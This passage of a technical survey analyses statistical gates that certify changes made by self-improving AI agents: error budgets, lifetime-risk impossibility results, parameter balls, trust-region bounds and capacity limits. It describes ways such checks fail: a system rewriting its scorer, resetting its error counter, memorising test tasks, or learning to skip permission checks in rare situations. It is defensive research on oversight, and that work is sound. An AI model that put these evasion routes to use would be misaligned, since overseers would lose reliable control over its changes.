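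On this evidence, a developer who worries about harmful changes and doesn't mind a few useless ones should prefer separate tests over 40 rounds. But their good results depend on the candidates in these simulations. The worst-case bound on risk for separate tests over 40 rounds is above 100%, while the shared budget limits the risk for any proposer, including one whose changes are almost all bad.

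Wu and colleagues also used the gate on a real learning system, an image classifier for the 100 categories of photographs in ImageNet-100. In each of two rounds, they continued training the current model at three different learning rates and chose the version that performed best on development data. The current model and the chosen version then both classified 25,000 images drawn at random from a reserved pool.

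- In the first round, the candidate alone was right on 3,941 images and the incumbent alone on 954. The gate accepted the candidate. On a separate set of images, accuracy had risen from 65.4% to 77.4%.
- In the second round, the candidate had looked 0.4 points better on the development data, but the counts were 401 and 405. The gate kept the incumbent.

Two decisions show that the procedure works in practice, but they are too few to measure its error rate. A separate 5% test would also have rejected the second candidate. The certificate applies to the pool of about 50,000 images used in both rounds. Drawing images at random each time makes the test valid for that pool, but a system given enough feedback could improve on those images without improving on others.

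In the revision, Wu and colleagues also rechecked some of their older experiments. On CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, 30 paired runs gave an average gain of 2.2 points, but the lower bounds in the original chart were negative, so they do not count the gain as a certified improvement.

### Gains on failed tasks and losses elsewhere

An agent that edits itself usually starts from its failures, as the coding agent does when it reads its logs. A change that repairs those failures can break tasks that already worked. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, therefore divide the change in the average score into two parts:

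$$J(q)-J(p)=L+(1-Z)R.$$

Here $Z$ is the share of tasks that the incumbent fails, $L$ is what those tasks contribute to the overall change, and $R$ is the average change on the tasks it already solves. If the gate ensures that scores on the solved tasks move by at most $d$ on average, in either direction, then $R$ is at least $-d$. The candidate is a real improvement whenever

$$L>(1-Z)\,d.$$

Suppose the coding agent solves 40 of 100 tasks and $d$ is 0.1. The candidate could lose up to four of those 40 tasks, so it must solve more than four of the 60 that the agent failed. The working rule also adds a margin for measurement error. Accepting a change under this rule certifies both that it is an improvement and a minimum size for the gain. If the error budget covers the whole run, these minimum gains can be added together.

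This rule creates a performance ceiling. The possible gain on failed tasks shrinks as the agent improves, but the allowance for losses does not. An agent that solves 90% of its tasks can gain at most ten points. With $d=0.1$ and a margin of five points for measurement error, the rule requires a gain of more than 14 points, so no further change can pass. With these values, the ceiling is about 86%.

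The ceiling comes from assuming the worst about every candidate. Cai and colleagues show that a gate can exceed it by measuring how much each candidate loses on solved tasks and subtracting only that loss plus a margin for error. A harmless change can then pass even if it gains little.

Progress still takes more runs to verify as scores approach perfect. If $u$ is the distance from a perfect score, any gate with a reasonable error rate needs at least $Z/(10u)$ runs of the candidate in the worst case. The bound's value is too low to be useful, at two runs for $Z=0.2$ and $u=0.01$, but its growth matters because it doubles each time $u$ halves. The evaluation plan that Cai and colleagues prove sufficient needs roughly $1/u^2$ tasks and $1/u^2$ runs of each version on every task, so its total number of runs grows roughly as $1/u^4$, much faster than the bound.

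Another experiment measured how many good changes a cautious gate misses. On DS-1000, a benchmark of data science programming, a fixed model produced 288 harness changes, and a gate used 48 validation tasks to decide which to accept. In later measurements on other tasks, about a third of the changes appeared to meet the target, but the gate had approved only two, so the system was held back more by a lack of evidence than by a lack of good ideas. One rejected change proved to be worth at least 5.6 percentage points on the later tasks. Its estimated gain on failed tasks had been well above the requirement, but with so few validation tasks, the lower bound on that gain was just below the requirement.

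### A statistical gate inside a larger agent

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds a statistical gate into a complete agent called SEA. The language model stays fixed, but SEA can edit its harness and adjust how often it uses each of several strategy instructions. A ledger records each decision and how much of the error budget it used. The gate for harness edits follows the Statistical Gödel Machine, but also subtracts an allowance for how an edit may shift the data the system uses to evaluate itself.

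Sengupta tested SEA on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the agent solved 29 tasks when the new mechanisms were off and 34 when they were on. With GLM 5.2, it went from 24 to 28. Each figure comes from a single run.

These results provide almost no evidence about the gate for harness edits, because Sengupta turned it off in the full runs. A round with this gate took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven minutes for all the other scheduled algorithms combined. When Sengupta ran the gate alone, it accepted no edits, so the agent was the same as in the comparison run, but it solved 36 tasks instead of 29. Chance alone can therefore produce a difference of seven tasks, which is larger than the reported gains of five and four.

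The theory is also incomplete, because Sengupta takes each statistical tool from published work but does not prove that the combination is safe when the system generates its own data and candidates. In addition, the gate accepts an edit if the lower bound on its gain is above a small negative tolerance. Unless the developer sets the tolerance to zero, this rule allows edits that make the system slightly worse, and a long series of approvals could lead to the bio-creep that Feng and colleagues found.

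### What the system must not be able to change

All of these gates need a *protected layer* that the self-changing system cannot alter. It contains the evaluator, the test data and the accounting, each of which supports a step of the argument. The trajectory theorem compares two versions under one scoring rule, so the comparison is meaningless if the candidate can rewrite the scorer. The limit $\alpha_k$ assumes that the candidate was final before the gate drew its data, and a system that could read the tasks in advance could store the answers.

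It is easier to overlook that the counter $k$ must carry over between attempts. If the agent could reset it before each attempt, every test would run at the lenient first level of 2.5%. After 40 attempts, the union bound on the overall error probability would reach 100%, even though each test was valid. The deployed system must also be the one the gate tested. In the ImageNet-100 run, Wu and colleagues checked this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the accepted weights with that of the model that started the next round.

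Developers can protect these parts in ordinary ways. In Xu's evaluations, the reference answers and grading tests enter the environment only after the agent has finished, and a script then searches the records for signs of cheating. SEA guides its search with tests it writes from the bug report, and the benchmark's tests are used only for the final measurement. Wei and colleagues let an agent revise its internal checks but not the final assessment.

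The layer also limits how far self-improvement can go. An agent that invents a better benchmark cannot adopt it through the gate, because a certificate under the old scoring rule does not justify a new rule. The old benchmark will eventually need replacing, because once the incumbent solves every task in it, no candidate can score higher and the gate rejects every candidate. Someone outside the loop then has to choose the next benchmark and decide whether it measures what people want, and the error budget does not cover a mistake in that choice.

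## Lifetime risk limits and continued progress

When a whole run shares one error budget, later tests have to be stricter than earlier ones, and eventually almost nothing may pass. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that over an endless run, a large class of gates must either let the risk grow without limit or accept only a limited number of good changes. The central theorem is correct, but it assumes that the gate has equally strong evidence in every round. A gate that runs candidates on test tasks can collect more evidence in later rounds.

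### Two sums

Scrivens considers gates that check safety, so a good change is a safe one. In round $n$ the gate has a false acceptance rate $\delta_n$, the probability that it accepts a bad change, and a true positive rate $\mathrm{TPR}_n$, the probability that it accepts a good one. A gate allows safe self-improvement, in Scrivens's definition, if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\delta_n<\infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\mathrm{TPR}_n=\infty.$$

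The sum of the $\delta_n$ is the expected number of wrong acceptances if every proposal is bad. The sum of the $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ is the expected number of correct acceptances if every proposal is good. As with soundness and completeness, either condition is trivial to meet alone.

Scrivens writes that a finite risk sum makes the system "almost surely safe", which is too strong. If the rounds are independent and every proposal is bad, the chance of never accepting one is the product of the factors $1-\delta_n$. A finite sum makes this product positive, provided that no $\delta_n$ equals 1, but doesn't make it 1. For example, if $\delta_n=1/(n+1)^2$, the rates add up to about 0.64 and the product is exactly one half, so half of all such runs include a wrong acceptance. A finite sum does make the number of wrong acceptances almost surely finite, as Scrivens correctly states in the introduction.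 The difference matters because a single unsafe successor may propose all the later changes.

### Why a low error rate costs good changes

Suppose the gate judges each candidate by some measured features $x$. The features of good candidates follow a distribution $P^+$ and those of bad candidates a distribution $P^-$, and the two overlap. Let $A_n$ be the set of feature values that the gate accepts in round $n$, and let $\ell(x)$ be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier $x$ is for a good candidate than for a bad one. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, then gives for any $r>1$

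$$\mathrm{TPR}_n=\int_{A_n}\ell\,dP^-\;\le\;\Big(\int \ell^{\,r}\,dP^-\Big)^{1/r}\Big(\int_{A_n}dP^-\Big)^{1-1/r}=C_r\,\delta_n^{\,1-1/r}.$$

The constant $C_r$ depends on how much the two distributions overlap, not on the gate. To make few errors, the gate must accept only feature values that bad candidates rarely have, and because the distributions overlap, good candidates rarely have those values either.

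Now let the risk fall at least as fast as a power of the round number, $\delta_n\le c/n^p$ with $p>1$. Summing the bound gives

$$\sum_n\mathrm{TPR}_n\le C_r\,c^{\,1-1/r}\sum_n n^{-p(1-1/r)},$$

and the right-hand side is finite if $r>p/(p-1)$ and $C_r$ is finite for such an $r$. The expected number of good changes accepted over an endless run is then finite too.

That number can be very small. Suppose the features follow normal distributions whose means are one standard deviation apart, a separation of $\Delta=1$. The schedule that Wu and colleagues suggested, $0.05/[k(k+1)]$ for the $k$-th test, is always below $0.05/k^2$. With $r=3$, the bound is about $2.72\times0.136\times3.60\approx1.3$. Even if every proposal were good, a gate with this separation would accept, on average, at most about 1.3 of them over its lifetime.

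Scrivens acknowledges an exception to this result. The schedule $\delta_n=1/(n\ln^2 n)$, starting at $n=2$, has a finite sum, but it falls so slowly that the sum of $\delta_n^{\,1-1/r}$ is infinite, and Hölder's inequality no longer limits progress. For normal distributions, the true positive rates do add up to infinity under this schedule. When the permitted error $\delta$ is small, the best gate accepts good changes roughly $e^{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}}$ times as often as bad ones, and this factor eventually outgrows $\ln^2 n$. An appendix to the paper claims to extend the impossibility to every finite risk sum, but it relies on a bound that grows with the number of rounds, so it doesn't establish this.

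### A million rounds

Nobody runs a system forever, so Scrivens also works out the most that a gate can accept in $N$ rounds if its false acceptance rates add up to $B$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on testing, the best gate with a given false acceptance rate accepts the candidates with the highest likelihood ratios. For normal distributions its true positive rate is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\delta)+\Delta)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. This function is concave in $\delta$, so the best policy divides the risk equally among the rounds, and the ceiling is

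$$U^*(N,B)=N\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(B/N)+\Delta\big).$$

For a million rounds with $B=1$ and $\Delta=1$, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Each round may use a risk of $B/N=10^{-6}$, and $\Phi^{-1}(10^{-6})\approx-4.753$.
2. Adding the separation gives $-3.753$.
3. $\Phi(-3.753)\approx0.0000872$, and a million times that is about 87.

A smaller risk total lowers the ceiling sharply:

| Rounds | Ceiling for $B=1$ | Ceiling for $B=0.01$ |
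|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 32.7 | 0.87 |
| 1,000,000 | 87.2 | 2.0 |

The figure of 87 assumes $B=1$, which means one expected wrong acceptance if every proposal is bad. Few developers would accept that risk. In a million independent rounds, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance would be about 63%, and without independence it could be as high as 100%. Setting $B=0.01$ keeps the chance at or below 1%, but only two good changes get through. With a lifetime budget of 5%, the ceiling is about 7.6 good changes. If half the proposals are good, these ceilings and the expected number of errors are halved.

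Whether 87 accepted changes are too few depends on how much each one improves the system, which the ceiling doesn't take into account. A success rate can't rise by five percentage points more than 20 times, so 87 acceptances would be plenty for a gate that let through only gains of that size. Scrivens argues that any finite target is arbitrary because a self-improving system has no natural stopping point. That is fair for an open-ended score, but a gate with a fixed benchmark has a stopping point at 100%.

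### What the gate measures

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tests the theory on a small neural network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. Most of the 18 gates used the network's 240 parameters, or summary statistics such as their average, to predict whether a randomly altered version would hit something. All 18 failed to meet the two conditions. One was a deep network that classified every training example correctly, but on new changes its false acceptance rates added up to 52 and its true positive rates to only 66.

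These failures support the theorem less than they appear to. The standard classifiers kept their usual thresholds, so their error rates stayed roughly constant, and a constant rate has an infinite sum whether or not the theorem is true. A fair test would have tightened the thresholds from round to round and measured how many good changes still passed. The experiments give stronger evidence that parameters alone reveal very little about behaviour. On three other simulated robots, Scrivens measured separations of only 0.059 to 0.091. At $\Delta=0.09$ and $B=1$, the ceiling for a million rounds is about 1.6, hardly better than accepting changes at random.

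Another experiment in the same paper suggests a way around this limit. It tested three more gates, which simulated each candidate before judging it. One gate rejects any candidate it catches breaking a safety rule. With short simulations, its false acceptance rates added up to 54 over 200 rounds and its true positive rates to 146. With access to the full safety evaluation, the totals were 0 and 78. The second gate's false acceptance total also fell, from 17 to 0, but the third's rose from 34 to 52. Scrivens explains that the two gates with zero totals in effect run the full evaluation, which takes 0.41 seconds per candidate.

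That explanation is a significant concession, because the full evaluation separates safe from unsafe candidates perfectly for the scenarios it covers, and Scrivens lists perfect separation among the cases where the theorem does not apply. The coding agent's gate, which compares task counts, is another such case if the runs are repeatable. The preferred solution in both papers is instead a gate that accepts a change only if it is small enough to be provably harmless.

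Scrivens considers gates that learn from earlier rounds, and argues that learning only lets a gate choose a different compromise between errors and acceptances from the same available set. This holds as long as the gate evaluates the same features. Running the candidate on more tasks gives the gate new evidence, which makes better compromises available. The paper's extension to distributions that change over time doesn't cover this case, because it requires the difference between good and bad candidates to stay below one fixed bound in every round.

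### How much more evidence a later test needs

If one test result separates good from bad candidates by $\Delta_1$ standard deviations, the average of $m$ independent results separates them by $\Delta_1\sqrt m$. For the gate to keep accepting good changes as $\delta$ shrinks, the separation must grow like $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}$, so $m$ only has to grow like $\ln(1/\delta)$.

The sample-size formula from the Statistical Gödel Machine gives actual numbers. For a gain of ten percentage points, a total budget of 5% and an 80% chance of acceptance, the tenth test needed 3,269 tasks. The thousandth test has a much smaller error limit:

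- $\alpha_{1000}=0.05/(1000\times1001)\approx5\times10^{-8}$, and $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_{1000})}\approx4.100$.
- Adding 1.269 for the 80% chance and squaring gives about 28.83.
- Multiplying by 200 gives 5,766 tasks.

The error limit is about 9,100 times smaller than at the tenth test, but the gate needs only 76% more tasks. The millionth test would need 9,256 tasks. With this schedule, $\ln(1/\alpha_k)$ is roughly $2\ln k+\ln 20$, so the number of tasks grows with the logarithm of the test number.

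Such a gate meets both of Scrivens's conditions. Its error limits add up to 5% and fall as $1/k^2$, a power law of the kind that seemed to rule out continued progress. Yet in every round it accepts a change worth ten points with a probability of at least 80%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the distributions of test results for good and bad candidates move further apart as the number of tasks grows. The guarantee applies only if a ten-point improvement turns up, and there can't be many of those because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

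### When a stall is certain

Wu and colleagues prove a related result in an appendix, and it makes the role of evidence explicit. Suppose that no possible outcome of a test is more than $C$ times as likely for the actual candidate as it would be under a reference model with no real gain, and that the same $C$ works for every test. Suppose also that under the reference model the $k$-th test accepts with probability at most $\alpha_k$. Then the gate accepts the actual candidate with probability at most $C\alpha_k$. If the limits $\alpha_k$ add up to at most $\delta$, the expected number of acceptances over an endless run satisfies

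$$E[\text{acceptances}]\le C\sum_k\alpha_k\le C\delta.$$

The gate therefore almost surely stops accepting changes at some point. This corresponds to the limit $r \to \infty$ in Hölder's inequality, where the exponent becomes 1. The slow schedule $1/(n\ln^2 n)$ no longer allows the gate to accept changes forever, because the bound now holds for any finite risk sum. The schedule allowed this for normal distributions because their likelihood ratios are unbounded.

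A small example shows how progress can stall. Suppose each test consists of ten win-or-loss results, and a useless candidate wins each with probability one half. Any particular sequence of ten results then has a probability of 1/1,024. From the seventh test onwards, the schedule $0.05/[k(k+1)]$ permits a smaller error probability than that. A gate that always accepted a perfect score would exceed its limit, so no result can guarantee acceptance. The gate could stay within the limit by accepting a perfect score only some of the time, but it would have to do so ever more rarely. Spending more on computers does not help unless the developer also allows more than ten results per test.

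With a cap of 512 results, the theorem still applies, but $C$ is $2^{512}$ and the bound on acceptances has 153 digits, which is too large to help predict when the gate will stop. In practice, progress slows long before then. For a gain of 0.1, Wu and colleagues calculate that the best possible test of 512 results would accept the candidate 62% of the time at the first attempt and 4% at the fortieth.

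A cap on the number of results does not always force a stall. If a single result can be arbitrarily strong evidence, as with normally distributed measurements, no finite $C$ exists. A chance of acceptance that falls to zero does not guarantee a stall either, since chances of $1/k$ fall to zero but still add up to infinity. Wu and colleagues cautiously conclude that a lifetime limit on errors does not by itself force a system to stop improving.

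A developer can also keep a risk-capped gate accepting changes by weakening its guarantee. Resetting the error budget every year limits the risk per year rather than over the system's lifetime. Some statistical procedures limit the expected share of accepted changes that are bad, rather than the chance of accepting any bad change. This suits a system whose bad changes are easy to undo, but over an endless run the number of bad changes can grow without limit even if their share stays low.

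### What remains is mostly cost

If the developer can always collect more evidence, a gate that seems stuck needs more of it, and the amount depends mostly on the size of the gains. By the same formula, detecting a gain of one percentage point at the thousandth test takes about 576,500 tasks. If both versions run every task and each run takes five minutes, that is 11 years on one machine.

The number of runs a gate needs rises as a score approaches its maximum, however the tasks are chosen. Cai and colleagues prove a lower bound on this number that holds even for gates that pick each task based on earlier results and can stop at any point. Their proof compares two candidates that behave identically except on the tasks the incumbent fails. One candidate closes half of the remaining gap to a perfect score, and the other widens the gap by the same amount. The gains a developer gives up because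 they would take too many runs to confirm are small on the benchmark but can still be valuable. For example, going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a point but removes nine out of ten failures.

More evidence does not help when the proposer has run out of good changes. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which the first accepted change is a real improvement, but the improved system can never again produce a change that qualifies. To find out whether a stalled system lacks good proposals or the evidence to accept them, they suggest measuring a random sample of its proposals, including rejected ones, on fresh tasks. If few are good, the problem is the proposer. If many are good but the gate accepted hardly any, the gate lacked evidence.

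By this standard, their experiment on data science tasks, in which the gate approved only two of 288 changes, is less clear-cut than the overall figures suggest. The model produced the changes in three ways. For one of them, an estimated 26% of the changes met the target, but the 90% interval runs from 3% to 48%, so the proposer may still have been the main problem there.

If a model must be evaluated from its weights alone, or if a harm appears only after a year of use and the decision is due next month, more computing cannot remove the limit on evidence per decision. With overlapping evidence of bounded strength and a finite limit on lifetime risk, the gate that approves changes will eventually stop accepting them, including good ones.

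## Limiting how far each change may go

A gate that accepts only changes too small to do harm needs much less evidence about each candidate, because one thorough check of the incumbent covers every candidate close enough to it. The guarantee depends on whether the gate measures how far the parameters move, how much the behaviour changes, or how large a family of predictors the system could reach.

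### A ball of safe parameters

Suppose a network with parameters $\theta_0$ steers a robot. Simulations show that on a fixed list of journeys it never comes closer than a distance $m$ to an obstacle. Suppose also that moving the parameters by a distance $d$ shifts the robot's path by at most $Ld$ at any moment. The number $L$ is a *Lipschitz constant*. The *ball verifier* that Scrivens proposes accepts a candidate $\theta$ if

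$$\|\theta-\theta_0\|<r,\qquad r=\frac{m}{L}.$$

The candidate's path then differs from the checked path by less than $L\cdot m/L=m$. Since the checked path stays at least $m$ away from every obstacle, the candidate cannot hit one. If $m$ and $L$ are correct, the gate therefore never accepts a candidate that is unsafe on the listed journeys.

In Scrivens's robot experiment, $m$ was 0.326 and the estimate of $L$ was 44.57, so the radius was about 0.0073. Measuring a candidate's distance took 0.01 milliseconds, far less than a full safety evaluation. The gate accepted all 500 random changes, and none was unsafe.

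To get this result, Scrivens made the changes about 30 times smaller than those used to test the first failed classifiers. At the original scale, a typical change moves the network's 240 parameters by about 0.155, or 21 times the ball's radius, and fewer than one change in a million falls inside the ball. At the smaller scale, practically every change falls inside it, so a gate that accepted everything would have had the same perfect record.

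The radius can also become tiny as networks grow. An estimate of $L$ from random samples may be too low, so Scrivens also calculated $L$ from the equations for networks with up to 17,408 parameters. The radius fell from 0.009 for the smallest network, with 84 parameters, to 0.00003 for the largest.

### The test on GPT-2

Scrivens also tried the gate on GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. The experiment kept those parameters fixed and trained 147,456 additional ones. It counted the model as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice its value after training. A model can meet this standard and still give dangerous advice.

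All 50 random changes inside a ball of radius 2.53 were safe. But only eight of the 100 changes outside it were unsafe, so the gate would have rejected 92 safe ones. The paper's true positive rate of 0.352 is the 50 accepted candidates divided by all 142 safe ones. This rate depends on how many candidates Scrivens drew from each side of the boundary.

Scrivens got the radius of 2.53 by capping it at half the length of the whole parameter vector. With a margin of 16.31 and an estimated $L$ of 0.168, the formula gives a radius of about 97, some 19 times the vector's full length. Scrivens estimated $L$ by changing the parameters in 100 random directions and multiplying the result by five. Without the cap, some of the eight unsafe models would probably have been approved, since it seems unlikely that all of them were more than 97 units away.

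Inside the ball, perplexity never rose by more than about 0.05. But random changes are a weak test, because in 147,456 dimensions a random step of length 2.53 typically moves only about 0.007 along any one direction, including a harmful one. Training moves the parameters in a chosen direction, so it can do more damage over the same distance.

An appendix derives constants for language models from their architecture. For GPT-2, these constants give a radius of about 0.00018 per layer, which is 14,000 times smaller than the radius in the test and allows three or four training steps. The proof of this radius is incomplete. The derivation ends with a check that multiplies each layer's constant by the amplification in all later layers, but the proposition stating the result omits this factor, and the radii seem to be calculated without it.

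### Why the limit on classifiers does not apply to the ball

Scrivens argues that the ball lets good changes through without accepting any bad ones. If the features of good and bad candidates overlap, a classifier can avoid accepting bad changes only by rejecting every good one.

But the ball is itself an accept-reject rule, and its features are the candidate's parameters. For a fixed safety evaluation, each setting of the parameters is either safe or unsafe, so the two groups do not overlap. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a perfect classifier that sees all the parameters. It does apply to a gate that sees only a summary, such as the average parameter, which safe and unsafe networks can share. Several of the classifiers that failed in Scrivens's experiments saw all 240 parameters, so their failure shows how little they had learned from their training examples. The ball has an advantage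 because it also uses a margin and a Lipschitz constant, which the classifiers did not have.

The numerical comparison is also misleading. Scrivens compares about 500,000 acceptances in a million rounds for the ball with at most 87 for a classifier. If the ball stays where it is, all 500,000 accepted versions lie within $r$ of the same point. If the true score also changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, none of them can be more than $Kr$ better than the starting version. In one experiment, an optimiser chose the direction of every step inside a fixed ball. The gate accepted all 200 steps, the network ended near the edge of the ball, and its performance rose by 2.95%.

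### Limiting the change in behaviour

The distance between a system's old and new parameters is a crude measure of how much its behavior has changed. For example, reordering a network's neurons can move its parameters a long way without changing any output. In reinforcement learning, a more direct measure is the change in a policy's probabilities of choosing each action.

A new policy that looks better than the old one can turn out worse, because the developer judges it in the situations the old policy encounters. A new version of the coding agent might choose better edits in familiar files but open unfamiliar ones more often and make mistakes there. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) therefore mix the two policies. At each decision, the system follows the new policy $\pi'$ with a small probability $\alpha$ and the old policy $\pi$ otherwise.

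Let $\eta$ be the average reward on a scale from 0 to $R$, with a reward $t$ steps ahead discounted by $\gamma^t$. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the old policy's average choice in the same situation. Let $\mathbb{A}$ be the average advantage of the new policy's actions in the situations that the old policy encounters, and $\varepsilon$ the size of the largest average advantage or disadvantage in any one situation. Then

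$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}})-\eta(\pi)\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A}-\frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

The first term is the expected gain. The second allows for harm in unfamiliar situations, which requires the new policy to depart from the old one twice, first to reach such a situation and then to act badly in it. For small $\alpha$ the harm is therefore proportional to $\alpha^2$, while the gain is proportional to $\alpha$. If $\mathbb{A}$ is positive, a small enough step must be an improvement, so the bound addresses the direction of a change as well as its size.

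Kakade and Langford show that if a system follows a new policy in a fraction $\alpha=(1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}/4R$ of its decisions and its old policy in the rest, its performance improves by at least $\mathbb{A}^2/8R$. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\mathbb{A}$ is the new policy's advantage over the old one, and $R$ is the maximum reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, $\alpha$ is at most 0.0025. If the advantage is a tenth of the maximum reward, the system may follow the new policy in only one decision out of 4,000, and the guaranteed gain is 0.125% of the maximum reward.

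Mixtures are awkward to use with neural networks. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result to any new policy. They measure change by *total variation*, the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others, and take its largest value $\alpha$ over all situations. With $\eta$ now the total discounted reward and $\varepsilon$ the largest advantage or disadvantage of any single action,

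$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}})\;\ge\;L(\pi_{\text{new}})-\frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2.$$

Here $L$ is the score the new policy would get if it encountered the same situations as the old one. Three calculations give the largest step for which a gain is guaranteed at a discount factor of 0.99.

1. At best, the new policy moves a probability of $\alpha$ from actions with advantage $-\varepsilon$ to actions with advantage $+\varepsilon$. This gains $2\alpha\varepsilon$ per decision, and the discounted number of decisions is $1/(1-0.99)=100$, so the predicted gain is at most $200\,\alpha\varepsilon$.
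2. Since $0.99/0.01^2=9{,}900$, the penalty is $39{,}600\,\varepsilon\alpha^2$.
3. The gain exceeds the penalty only if $\alpha<200/39{,}600\approx0.005$.

An agent that skips a permission check in 1% of cases could therefore skip it in at most about 1.5% after one such update. This strongly limits sudden changes but makes learning extremely slow.

Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that with the theoretical penalty the steps "would be very small". Their practical algorithm instead limits the *average* change over the situations encountered, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. This algorithm usually improved simulated robots and Atari players, but it no longer guarantees improvement. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) bounds the loss from one step. With a typical KL limit of 0.01 and a discount of 0.99,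 the bound is about $1{,}400\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the new policy's largest average advantage or disadvantage in any situation. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100, so when $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.07 the bound is larger than any possible loss.

The original guarantee also assumes the developer knows the advantages exactly. In large problems, a neural network has to estimate them, and *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) points out that errors in the estimates often misdirect the updates.

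### The same limit for language models

The 2015 bound is still the theoretical basis for training methods such as the one in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026). For a language model, each decision is a choice of the next token (a word or part of a word), and an undiscounted reward comes at the end of the answer. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the bound for this case, with a penalty that grows roughly with the square of the answer's length.

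That makes the guarantee useless for long answers. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider answers of 4,096 tokens with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token. The older bound allows the predicted gain to be wrong by up to 1,677, although the maximum reward is 1. Limiting the possible error to 0.1 would require a divergence below about $6\times10^{-9}$ at each token. Li and colleagues derive tighter bounds and describe the resulting guarantees as the first meaningful ones for long answers. But in their example the best bound is 8.2, or 4.1 with more information about the two policies, and both still exceed the entire range of rewards.

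Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual training method, does not enforce a limit of this kind. For each token the model produces, PPO removes the incentive for further change once the token's probability has risen or fallen by more than about 20% of its old value. Qi and colleagues give two examples of the effect.

- A token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio is 100, so PPO blocks the update, although less than one percentage point of probability has moved.
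- A token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is about 0.81, so PPO allows the update, although 19 percentage points have moved.

If the agent uses the second token to ask for permission, one allowed update raises the chance that the agent does something else from 1% to 20%. Qi and colleagues replace the ratio with an estimate of how much probability has moved, which blocks changes like this one.

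Limiting the average change also allows large changes in rare situations. Li and colleagues describe a model that changes drastically in one situation and not at all elsewhere. As that situation becomes rarer, the average change falls towards zero, while the change within it stays just as large. An update could teach the coding agent to delete a database after one particular request and still have a negligible average divergence. Li and colleagues' training method ignores every answer in which any token exceeds the limit, but it can only check situations that appear in the sampled answers.

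### Limiting what the system could learn

Some modifications, such as adding memory or new input features, change what a system can learn next. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when a system that modifies itself in this way can still learn reliably from data. The answer depends on *capacity*, a statistical property distinct from how capable the system is. They measure it by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of predictors can label in every possible way.

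In their example, a learner classifies numbers between −1 and 1 by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree $d$ can change sign up to $d$ times, so the family's capacity, the size of the largest set of points it can label in every possible way, is $d+1$. Raising the degree never worsens the best fit to the training data. With 20 training points, degree 19 is enough to fit any labels perfectly, even labels from coin flips, so a perfect fit is no evidence about the next point's label. If the learner may raise the degree whenever its score improves, every step can look justified while the capacity keeps growing.

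Their main theorem concerns the union of all families the system could reach under its own rule for accepting changes. Some fixed amount of data is enough to find a nearly best predictor in this union, whatever the data's distribution, if and only if the union has finite capacity. Limiting each family's capacity separately is not enough, because each family could contain a single predictor, and so have capacity zero, while together they could produce every possible labelling.

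Wang and colleagues turn this into a gate with two conditions. The candidate's family must lie within a larger family $G$ that the developer fixes in advance, with capacity at most $K$. And the candidate must reduce the error on a validation set by at least $2\varepsilon_V+\tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest true improvement worth accepting. The allowance $\varepsilon_V$ is large enough that, with high probability, the validation error of *every* predictor in $G$ is within $\varepsilon_V$ of its true error. Writing $\hat R$ for validation error and $R$ for true error,

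$$R(\text{new})\le\hat R(\text{new})+\varepsilon_V\le\hat R(\text{old})-\varepsilon_V-\tau\le R(\text{old})-\tau.$$

Every accepted change therefore lowers the true error by at least $\tau$. The guarantee covers all of $G$ at once, so the gate can reuse one validation set for the whole run without dividing an error budget among the rounds. The minimum decrease in error also limits the number of acceptances. If the initial error is 30%, the best predictor in $G$ has an error of 10% and $\tau$ is one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 20 changes.

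The drawback is that the validation set must grow roughly as $(K+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon_V^2$ for an error probability $\delta$. If the unspecified constant is 1, an allowance $\varepsilon_V$ of 0.05 and an error probability of 5% require 9,600 examples for polynomials up to degree 20. For the coding agent, suppose the model stays fixed and the whole harness must fit into 10,000 bytes. Fewer than $2^{80{,}001}$ such harnesses exist, and labelling $k$ points in every way takes $2^k$ different predictors, so the capacity $K$ is at most 80,000. The same formula then gives about 32 million validation tasks. If the agent could also change the weights of a large model, it would need far more.

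The theorem concerns a guarantee for every possible distribution of data, so it is less alarming than it may sound. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often predict well even though their capacity is too high for any such guarantee. Their proof that self-modification can destroy learnability also assumes a score that directly rewards higher capacity. Without that reward, once the polynomial learner fitted its training data perfectly, raising the degree further would not improve its score, at least until new data arrived.

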